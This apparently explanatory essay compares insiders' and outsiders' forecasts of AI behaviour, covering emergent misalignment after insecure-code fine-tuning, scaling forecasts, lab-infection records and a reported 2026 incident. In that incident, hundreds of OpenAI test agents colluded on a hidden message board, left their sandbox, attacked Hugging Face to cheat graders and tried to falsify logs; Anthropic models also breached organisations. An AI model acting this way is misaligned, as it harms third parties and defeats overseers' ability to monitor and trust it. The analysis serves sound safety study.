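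The two main referees for *Nature*, which published the paper, also disagreed about whether the result was surprising. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, one found it "very surprising" that insecure code should lead to hatred of people. The other did not, because earlier research had found a single direction inside language models that controls whether they refuse requests, and a narrow set of examples might disturb that direction for requests of every kind. Betley's team replied that no longer refusing requests is different from volunteering to do harm, and pointed to its control experiments. The reply convincingly distinguishes the two effects. It also shows how easily an expert can explain a result afterwards in a way that would have led to a wrong prediction beforehand, because a model that had only stopped refusing would not praise Hitler to someone who was bored.

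One outsider, the pseudonymous researcher Janus, made a prediction that later evidence supported. Before reading the paper, Janus wrote that the effect would increase with the model's strength. GPT-4.1 came out about two months later, and the same training made about 50 percent of its answers misaligned. This is one success chosen from many comments, but Janus made the prediction without access to anything at OpenAI.

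### How large the effect is

The rates vary so much that someone who had predicted no effect at all would have been right about many models.

| Model | Training examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None added | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | about 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | about 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Insecure code | almost none |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Insecure code | about 6% |
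| Qwen2.5-32B, standard version | Insecure code | no effect found |
| Qwen2.5-32B, standard version | Bad advice on medicine, money or sport | 18–39% |

The figures for the Qwen models come from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025). They wanted a clearer case to study because the insecure-code version of Qwen Coder also gave incoherent answers a third of the time. They wrote new examples in which an assistant answers innocent questions with harmful advice. These examples had a much stronger effect, and more than 99 percent of the resulting answers were coherent. Turner and colleagues therefore regard the phenomenon as robust.

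A reader who commented on their post drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought that bad marriage advice is much closer to bad medical advice than to insecure code, and that training on insecure code had mostly failed to produce such advice in open models. He also pointed out that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the preregistered questions only 5.7 percent of the time, about the same as the 5.2 percent for a version trained to comply with harmful requests. The second *Nature* referee noted that the rate on those questions was about 3 percent or less for models other than GPT-4o. Betley's team answered that GPT-4.1's rate was much higher, and that a model that sometimes tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so only a few percent of the time.

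*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a larger replication on 12 open models, comparing training on insecure code with training on secure code. The researchers trained eleven of the models twice, with different random starting conditions, and the twelfth once. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which are among the largest, became more misaligned both times. Three models gave inconsistent results, six showed no consistent effect, and the one trained only once showed no effect. The measurements also have problems. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a January 2026 post, reports that the usual test also marked a small Qwen model as misaligned after training on ordinary, harmless data.

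The criticism weakens the claim that narrow training generally makes models malicious, but it makes the behaviour look even harder to predict. A forecaster would have needed to know which models would change, by how much, and that a user's stated reason for wanting insecure code would prevent the change. Researchers still have only a rough rule that larger models are more susceptible, but Turner and colleagues found the Gemma models less susceptible than others of their size.

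The researchers who discovered the effect were outsiders. They came from small nonprofits, universities and the UK's AI Security Institute, and none worked for a frontier company. They changed GPT-4o through a service that OpenAI sells, with computing credits that OpenAI supplied. According to the *Peer Review File*, OpenAI's automatic checks on customers' training data did not recognise the examples as malicious. That suggests that the company had not anticipated this danger, though some of its staff may have suspected it. OpenAI's researchers, who had access to the models' internals, then contributed much of the explanation. They found a feature they called a "toxic persona", which training on insecure code strengthens.

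### Predicting behaviour from the training data

A year and a half after the discovery, researchers had begun to predict such effects systematically. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a certain fault, such as deception or sycophancy, significantly more common. They found the answers by running the fine-tuning, using 17 models and 32 datasets, and then giving each model multiple-choice questions in which exactly one answer was misaligned.

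The researchers first asked leading AI models to forecast the results after reading a sample of the data. On a test set in which half the cases had gone wrong, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Models did worse than chance at forecasting the effects of their own training.

Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster that splits the task between an AI and a simple statistical formula. The AI reads the data and rates how consistently the data push a model towards the fault in question and towards misbehaviour in general. The formula combines these ratings with how often the fault appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model already chose the misaligned answer. The forecaster was right 69.7 percent of the time on the balanced test, although the models in the test were more capable than those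 it had learned from.

To check whether its probabilities were sensible as well, they used the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each forecast probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the fault appeared and 0 if it did not:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The fault appeared in about 22 percent of the test cases, so someone who always answered 22 percent would score about 0.17. The forecaster scored 0.134, a moderate improvement on knowing only how often the fault appears.

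This is good evidence that people can predict a model's behaviour without understanding its mechanism, since nothing in the forecaster explains what happens inside the model. It also suggests that an insider's practical knowledge might consist of a sense of what behaviour the training data tend to produce and a memory of how earlier runs turned out. Companies have far larger records of earlier runs than academics do. But Chen and colleagues tested no human forecasters, so their research doesn't show whether experienced developers have such a sense. Their questions also cover only one kind of training and a rather artificial measure of misbehaviour. When they used the method to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the models usually improved on the multiple-choice test, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

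### Forecasting the pace of progress

Researchers have made more organised comparisons of forecasts about the whole field. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, held a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were specialists, including AI researchers, and superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Some questions were about AI progress, including when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school pupils. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached the gold-medal standard.

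When the institute reviewed the forecasts later that year, it reported that the superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 percent. The specialists were closer, but both groups were badly wrong. Their Brier scores on this question would be about 0.95 and 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would have scored by answering 50 percent. The specialists also gave more probability than the superforecasters to the results that AI systems eventually reached on three other benchmarks. Across the questions on all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate.

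Technical knowledge therefore seems to have helped somewhat with forecasts about AI in particular. The comparison cannot show that working at a frontier company helps, because the specialists included academics and others who had never trained a frontier model. The AI questions are also closely related, because when AI improves faster than expected, it tends to do so on many benchmarks at once. The most optimistic forecasters will then look skilful on all of them, even if they would have done badly in a period of slow progress.

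Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky competed informally on the same Olympiad question in early 2022. Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI until the previous year, put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at about 8 percent. Yudkowsky, who has never worked at a frontier company, put it at 16 percent or more. The outsider was closer, but only by a factor of two and on one question, which would not be surprising even if Christiano were the better forecaster in general.

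The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts that includes people from the AI industry. The first results, published in November 2025, showed no systematic difference between the forecasts of industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. The typical expert expected slower progress than the heads of frontier companies do. If industry staff have private knowledge that changes their view of the next decade, it did not show in their answers. Agreement between these groups doesn't show who is right, though, and many of the questions concern 2030 or later.

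### The records of company heads and critics

The heads of AI companies have often predicted advances too early. In March 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, offered to bet him $1 million that it would not. Musk did not accept, and at the end of 2025 no system fitted his description. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this had come true for many teams at Anthropic. It was far from true of software companies generally. Amodei may have known much more about how his own engineers would work than about how engineers elsewhere would.

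Critics have made the opposite mistake. In March 2022, Marcus published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and GPT-4 four months after that. Marcus has replied that he meant a wall in reliability and reasoning, and models did continue to invent facts. But a reader who took the title as a forecast of slower progress would have been badly misled.

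Insiders disagreed at the end of 2024 about whether scaling would keep producing progress. Sutskever said that the age of scaling was over, while Altman wrote in November that "there is no wall". In an essay the following month, Narayanan and colleagues told readers to stop deferring to insiders, but they did not predict that progress would stop.

Jaffe and Sherburn also gave their research problems to older models, going back to 2023. Neither of their two measures shows the slowdown that many people feared, and one shows progress speeding up. That measure is how efficiently the leading models used computing power, relative to the best human attempt. Efficiency doubled every 14 months up to December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since, with a margin of error from 1.7 to 5.0 months. The other measure, the quality of the models' final results regardless of computing power, doubled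 every 14.6 months throughout.

Altman was therefore right that there was no wall. Sutskever was partly right too, since much of the later improvement came from training models to reason at length instead of just making them larger. Narayanan and colleagues were right that insiders had been unable to agree on where progress would come from, but a reader who ignored the insiders' optimism would have predicted worse than one who believed it. It is hard to judge from these examples which side predicts better. "There is no wall" gives no date or number, and Altman would have had reason to write it whether or not he believed it. The examples also depend on which forecasts people remember, and a different selection could make either side look foolish.

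### The missing contest

A fair comparison would ask insiders and informed outsiders the same questions about the same unreleased model, and record both groups' probabilities before the company ran the tests. Nobody appears to have published one. The closest example from insiders is OpenAI's advance prediction of GPT-4's error and coding scores, but no outsiders predicted the same figures.

It would need to be larger than most of the studies that exist. Suppose outsiders are right about a fraction *p*₁ of yes-or-no questions and insiders about *p*₂. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, each group would have to answer roughly

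$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

independent questions. If outsiders are right 60 percent of the time and insiders 70 percent, *n* is about 350. The 45 pairs that Wen and colleagues gave their experts could have revealed only a very large difference. The questions would also have to cover behaviour that nobody had yet observed, because an insider who has already seen a model's test results is reporting them, which takes access and no skill at prediction.

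Companies could run such a contest with little extra work, because they already test each model on hundreds of questions before release. Anthropic now has METR's staff working in its offices. If its own staff and METR's both recorded their forecasts before each round of tests, a year of releases might provide enough data to show whether training a model helps people predict what it will do.

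## Whether experience with one model carries over to the next

A developer who forecasts how a model will behave before it has been trained has to rely on her experience with earlier ones. Psychologists have studied when such experience makes someone's judgement worth trusting. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, started from opposite impressions of expert judgement. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who could often recognise the signs that a house was about to collapse. Daniel Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure of his assessments, but the training school's statistics showed that they had almost no predictive value.

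The two agreed that skilled intuition requires a regular environment, where signs a person could notice have stable connections to what happens next, and long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test did, although at first they could not say how. People who forecast politics many years ahead fail the first condition, so experience hardly helps them. In either case, an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgment is right.

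An expert can meet the conditions for one part of her job and not for another. Auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. The same is probably true of developers, so it makes sense to apply the conditions separately to each kind of judgement about a new model.

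| Judgement | Is the environment regular? | Is feedback prompt and clear? |
|---|---|---|
| How a training run will go | Largely | Yes, though full-size runs are few |
| How the next model will score on a known test | For averages and some single tests | Clear, but it comes only once per model |
| What agents will do rarely in new settings | Doubtful | Often late, ambiguous or missing |

### How a training run will go

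Engineers soon find out when a run has gone wrong, because a rising error is hard to misread. They also get plenty of practice, since experiments now account for more of the cost of developing a model than the final training run does (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, *Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026).

Most of those experiments use small models, so their value depends on whether the lessons hold for large ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on a model with 268 million. They varied the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that programmers choose before training. With only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit one. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it accurately predicted the larger model's error.

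The researchers traced the difficulty to the small models, which are much more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million weights, 7.9 percent of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best achievable error, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Someone who has tuned a small model thoroughly can therefore use her settings on a larger one with little adjustment, but careless tuning may lead her to conclude that there is no regularity to find.

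However, the evidence comes from very small models. The largest was more than 600 times smaller than OPT-175B, and the researchers warn that extrapolating the fitted law compounds small errors. Smooth trial runs also misled Marin's engineers, who were working with much larger models.

### Why smooth error does not give smooth abilities

A developer who has predicted the next model's average error still does not know what the model will be able to do, because a single skill or rare behaviour can change a lot without noticeably changing the average.

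All-or-nothing scoring adds to the difficulty. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right with probability *q*, and one mistake spoils the answer. If the steps are independent, the model succeeds with probability

$$P = q^{20}$$

When *q*, the success rate on each step, rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and then 0.99, the success rate on the whole task rises from 12 percent to 36 and then 82, so steady improvement on the steps looks like a sudden leap on the task. A developer who measured *q* directly might see the leap coming, but for many abilities nobody knows what the steps are.

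Multiple-choice tests have no such steps, and their scores are still hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, worked out why, using five families of models that are small and old by today's standards. A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text, including many that are not among the answers on offer. To score the model, researchers look only at the offered answers and rescale their probabilities:

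$$p_{\text{offered}}(\text{correct}) = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{answer}_i)}$$

On a multiple-choice question, a model gets the point if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than any other option. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 4 percent and the most probable wrong answer 3 percent, while a larger model gives them 6 and 8 percent. The larger model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the small model did, as expected from a scaling law, but it gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a developer would also have to predict how the probability of each wrong answer changes.

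Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much multiple-choice scoring reduces predictability. For each question on a test called ARC Challenge, they calculated the correlation between models' scores and the computing power used to train them. When the score was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. When they rescaled the probability to count only the offered answers, that share fell to 40 percent. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

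### How many abilities are predictable

The best-known count comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them, or 39 percent, performance improved smoothly and predictably as the models' error fell. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to interpret or showed no trend.

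That figure depends partly on a strict definition. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted a task as predictable only if its results lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation, so a task with a sudden but regular rise counted as unpredictable. It also depends on the set-up. Scores on one test of common sense rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used a different model design and number of answer choices. Even the text on which researchers measure the error matters. One collection of training data looked better for answering questions in a conversation when they measured the error on web pages, but another looked better when they used computer code.

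A model's average score over several tasks is easier to predict than its score on a single task. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), average accuracy on five tests followed the same curve as the error fell, across model sizes and training methods. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that scores on single tasks vary considerably between saved copies of a model, especially a small one, and cites several studies that found averages steadier. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that her next model will be better overall, but a regulator worried about one dangerous ability needs a forecast of that ability alone, which is less reliable.

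Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried a more modest kind of prediction. They collected scores from about 7,000 models on six tests and estimated the best score that developers could realistically reach with a given amount of computing power. For each test they fitted a curve that only 2 percent of models should exceed:

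$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{H}{1 + e^{-(a + \beta z)}}$$

Here *z* is the logarithm of the computing power used to train the underlying model. The curve rises from about *y*₀ and levels off at *y*₀ + *H*, while *a* and *β* set where the curve rises and how steeply. The researchers fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On hard mathematics problems, too many newer models scored above the curve, presumably because developers had found better ways to train them.

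Four out of six is better than 39 percent, but the two figures measure different things. The curve gives a limit for good models in general, and a particular model may fall well below it. The researchers also tested the curve only on newer models whose computing power fell within the earlier range, so this check does not show whether anyone can predict the performance of a model larger than all its predecessors. The curve was off by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a limit that ignored computing power.

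Experience also carries over less well when the training data change. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding that models with the same training data and the same error have the same abilities, even if nobody could have named those abilities in advance. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with nearly identical error differed substantially on particular tasks. Both findings can be true if those models were trained on different data. When a company changes its data between generations, the curve it fitted to the last model may no longer apply.

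According to the same paper, most forecasting methods require either a family of models trained at several sizes or test scores from many other models. A company has its own family of models, but outsiders such as academics can also make some of these forecasts using published scores, as Zhang, Jin and colleagues did.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Developers mostly learn how agents behave in unfamiliar settings by giving them tasks and watching. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult security tasks. It had reduced the models' safeguards to see what they could do. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

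Agents communicated with one another, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Judging by the agents' written reasoning, most were looking for information about the program that scored the tasks, so they could pass by cheating.

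*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of the incident and includes how long the company took to understand what its agents were doing.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | Security staff responded to an outage that agents had caused, without realising what the messages meant |
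| 8 July | Tests resumed, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the activity with the attack |

Hugging Face, the victim, knew about the attack before OpenAI, the developer, did. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

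People inside OpenAI had seen part of the problem seven weeks earlier. Kahneman and Klein consider noticing that something doesn't fit a mark of real expertise, and the team that saw the messages in May may well have had that ability. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages were, and as with the GPT-4o testers, the useful knowledge did not guide the decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

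### Could OpenAI have expected it?

Some of what happened was familiar to AI researchers, who have known for at least a decade about reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its makers did not intend. OpenAI had invested in finding and fixing such tricks, most of which were simple shortcuts. It also had data that suggested a problem. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. OpenAI had trained models to work together on some tasks, and it now believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of this training, but it arrived at this explanation only during the investigation.

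The behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the computer systems around it during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Someone whose experience came from ChatGPT would therefore have seen very little of the behaviour that mattered in July.

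Agents also influenced one another, whereas the earlier calculation of how many conversations a tester needs assumed that the conversations were independent. At the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90 percent of them soon joined in. A tester could have run a great many agents one at a time without learning what they would do together.

Feedback can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein discuss environments where this happens, which the psychologist Robin Hogarth called "wicked". In their example, an early twentieth-century doctor had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected the ones he had picked out. AI training can also mislead developers. When an agent cheats without being detected, it gets a high score, which its developer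 may mistake for skill, and training then makes the cheating more likely. OpenAI later found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and that training had reinforced it.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. If so, part of the failure was that OpenAI did not run the monitors on these tests. But the company had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the claim may overstate what they would have caught in July.

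The outsiders did no better. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she got badly wrong before she joined the investigation. She had assumed that only a few agents were involved, that reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled, and that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks. She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to try seriously to falsify the records of their actions. Six months earlier, she writes, a typical published case involved a single agent that altered a test or looked at a hidden answer.

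Cotra was guessing from incomplete public reports about an event that had already happened, so her list is not a fair test of forecasting. But it is a rare written record of what an informed outsider believed beforehand, and it suggests that experience with earlier models had misled her too.

The investigation could not establish what OpenAI's staff should have foreseen. Its agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well the safeguards worked. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and had about 1,300 records of agents' work, but they could not run the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

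### Anthropic's disclosure and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI first acknowledged its part in the attack, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The tests were misconfigured, and Anthropic presumably expected the models to leave real organisations alone, so it was mistaken about its own set-up as well as its models. At least three months passed between the earliest tests and the disclosure, including the time Anthropic took to notice the problem and investigate it.

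With GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, OpenAI found the problem itself, before the public could use the model. It had planned an October release but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its permissions, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The comparison with July is partly encouraging. In its August account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was developing new training to keep models within their tasks and permissions. The fault in GPT-6.1 Astra was a failure to stay within these limits, so OpenAI seems to have learned what to look for. But it had planned to release the model in October, which suggests it expected the model to pass. Developers may learn more from one model about what to test in the next than about what the results will be.

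### Correct expectations leave no headline

A developer could fairly object that these cases are weak evidence of how good her judgement usually is, because newspapers don't report on models that behave as staff expected. Research on expertise has a similar bias. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that researchers in Kahneman's tradition generally find errors more interesting than correct performance, and say that a psychology of judgement which ignores skill is "seriously blinkered".

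To find out how often developers are wrong, one would need to know how many of their expectations came true:

$$\text{share wrong} = \frac{\text{surprises}}{\text{surprises} + \text{correct expectations}}$$

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. We can't calculate an error rate from that number without also knowing how many expectations were correct. Ten surprises would be a terrible record alongside ten correct expectations, but a very good one alongside 2,000.

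Given this objection, the July attack alone doesn't show that developers usually misjudge their models. But the objection doesn't establish that they usually judge well, because the count of surprises is incomplete too. If an agent misbehaves and nobody notices, its developer will remember the test as having gone as expected. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically, which would help.

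An overall success rate could also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a developer has been right 2,000 times about ordinary behaviour and wrong all ten times about agents in new settings. Her overall record would be excellent, but it would be no reason to trust her about agents in the next new setting. Where expertise is fractionated, each kind of judgement needs a separate record.

Predictions that developers published before training could provide such records. Schaeffer and colleagues recall that when OpenAI released GPT-4, it argued that having some idea of a model's abilities before training could improve decisions about safety and release. But OpenAI published its GPT-4 forecasts together with the results, so readers could not tell whether it had left out other forecasts.

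No frontier developer appears to publish a regular list of predictions before it trains a model. Vague warnings before a release are no substitute. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI wrote that its Astra-class models "may have cyber-critical capabilities". The company already had Astra by then, and a claim that something may be true is almost impossible to disprove. A useful list would give probabilities and include dull predictions as well as alarming ones, so that readers could count how many came true.

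Outsiders have published a few forecasts that are easier to hold them to. Anyone with the test scores of newer models can check the limits that Zhang, Jin and colleagues fitted. At the end of August, Cotra predicted that by the end of February 2027 frontier agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, though checking that forecast will probably require access to a company's own tests.

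## What laboratory experience tells virologists about hazards

Like AI developers, virologists work on things that could do great harm and that the public cannot inspect. Their claim to know the hazard looks stronger, because they handle the hazardous thing itself. Over a career, a virologist sees spills and torn gloves, helps deal with exposures, and may know a colleague who fell ill from a sample. This experience stays useful because a known virus usually causes much the same disease from one year to the next. An AI developer's experience goes out of date sooner because each new model can behave in ways the last one did not.

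If this contrast is right, experience handling pathogens in the laboratory comes closer to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition than experience training models does. The public would then also have a reason to defer to virologists that it lacks for AI developers. But someone can know a virus very well and still judge poorly whether an experiment with it is too dangerous, because that question has several parts.

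### Four judgements about one experiment

| Judgement | What bench experience contributes | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| How often containment fails | Knowledge of where mistakes happen in one laboratory | Records from many laboratories |
| How an altered virus behaves in animals | Most of the evidence | Agreement among laboratories on methods |
| Whether the virus would spread among people | Animal results, as a partial guide | Data on human contacts, immunity and how soon anyone notices |
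| What an outbreak would cost | Some idea of how severe the disease is | Estimates of how many people would catch it, die of it or lose income |

Virologists study how viruses behave in animals, and nobody is better placed to judge that than the person who did the experiment. How a virus spreads among people and how much damage an outbreak does are mainly questions for epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. A virologist may have read a good deal of epidemiology, but her laboratory work does not teach her how many people a sick technician meets in a week.

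Containment is harder to classify. It fails in front of the people who work in the laboratory, so one would expect them to know how often it fails.

### How often containment fails

Microbiologists have long counted their own accidents. In 1951 two American researchers, Sulkin and Pike, surveyed about 5,000 laboratories and found 1,342 infections, 39 of them fatal. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) cites that survey and adds a more recent count, drawn from published reports, of 309 infections with 51 pathogens and eight deaths. Procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, caused 69 percent of the infections.

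Few of these infections involved the viruses that people worry about most. Half came from one kind of *Salmonella*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, and 109 of those were part of one outbreak among students and laboratory employees in the United States. Viruses caused 43 infections, only one of them influenza. Blacksell and colleagues also list 16 escapes of pathogens from containment. Most infected nobody, but 11 people caught SARS after it escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004.

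*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extended the period to 2024 and counted 712 infections. Three more years can hardly explain more than twice as many cases, so the total probably depends heavily on where researchers look and what they include. A single event can also account for most of a total. *Tracking the Threat, 50 Years of Laboratory-Acquired Infections* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Rojas-Chinchilla and colleagues, 2025) attributes 10,528 of about 11,900 infections over half a century to one leak of *Brucella* bacteria from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, in 2019.

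The records are incomplete whichever definition is used. Most reporting is voluntary. North America accounts for 79 percent of the cases that Blacksell and colleagues found, probably because more cases are reported there and not because laboratories are more careless. When a disease is already circulating, it may be impossible to tell whether a technician caught it at work or elsewhere. Blacksell and colleagues warn that their count could be only "the tip of the iceberg", and Dhawan and colleagues write that most causes are unknown or under-reported. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, every earlier list of such events is incomplete, partly because the lists rely on case studies that laboratories chose to write.

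A list of infections, like a list of AI incidents, also gives no rate unless one knows how much work people did without getting infected. The United States has better data for select agents, the dangerous pathogens and toxins that its government regulates most strictly. Laboratories that hold them must report any loss or release. Between 2004 and 2010 they made 639 reports of releases, according to Merler and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven of these involved an infection, and none of the infected people died or passed the disease on. Four of the eleven infections happened at biosafety level 3, the second strictest of four levels of containment. An average of 292 laboratories held select agents in each of the seven years, which makes 2,044 laboratory-years, so the rate at level 3 was at least

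$$\frac{4}{2{,}044} \approx 0.2\% \text{ per laboratory-year}$$

It was probably higher, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other levels.

At that rate, a virologist who spends 40 years in one laboratory has about a 92 percent chance that nobody there will get infected, since 0.998^40 is about 0.92. If the true rate were three times as high, the chance would still be about 79 percent. She therefore can't tell a fairly safe laboratory from one that is three times as dangerous from her own experience. She sees many more spills and near misses than infections, and she can learn from these which procedures are weak. But estimating how often a near miss turns into an infection also requires pooled records.

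Experience doesn't reliably prevent accidents either. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha et al., 2022) describes nine infections, mostly in people who had worked with pathogens for years. This is weak evidence that experience fails to protect, because experienced staff may do most of the dangerous work. In Singapore in 2003, a researcher working with samples of West Nile virus caught SARS. Skill in handling West Nile virus would have been little help, because the researcher did not know that another virus was present.

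Statistical models offer another way to use the pooled records. In *Modeling risk of inadvertent laboratory origin outbreaks*, Dhawan (2025) built one model to identify incidents that lead to a death and another to identify those that lead to a large outbreak. Given one incident that led to a death and one that did not, the first model ranks the fatal one as riskier 88 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for the large-outbreak model is 77 percent. Dhawan reports that both models had low precision and wide margins of error, so a safety officer could use them to decide which incidents to look at first, but they are poorly suited to estimating how likely a particular incident is to cause a death or a large outbreak.

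### An epidemiologist's estimate

All four judgements came up in a dispute about influenza. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, and a separate group had each altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 seldom infects humans, but it has killed about 60 percent of those with confirmed infections. Amid a public outcry, the researchers and their colleagues agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments for 60 days. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025) reports that they extended the pause to about a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments of this kind on influenza and two other viruses, pending a risk assessment.

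That December, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the stop and gave an example of how to do the assessment. Marc Lipsitch was an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby worked at a centre for health security. They multiplied three quantities:

$$\text{expected deaths} = p_{\text{infection}} \times p_{\text{spread}} \times D$$

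The first is the chance that a laboratory worker gets infected, the second is the chance that the infection escapes control and spreads widely, and *D* is the number of deaths in the resulting pandemic.

1. For the chance of infection they used the select-agent record, which gives 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. As an alternative they used records from the level 3 laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, where three people became infected in 634,500 hours of work. That is about 1 percent for each year of full-time work by one person.
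2. For the chance of spread they cited the simulation by Merler and colleagues, which gave about 10 to 20 percent, and simpler models, which gave anything from 5 to 60 percent. They used the wider range.
3. Multiplying the two gives a chance of causing a pandemic of between 0.01 and 0.1 percent per laboratory-year, or between 0.05 and 0.6 percent per full-time worker-year.
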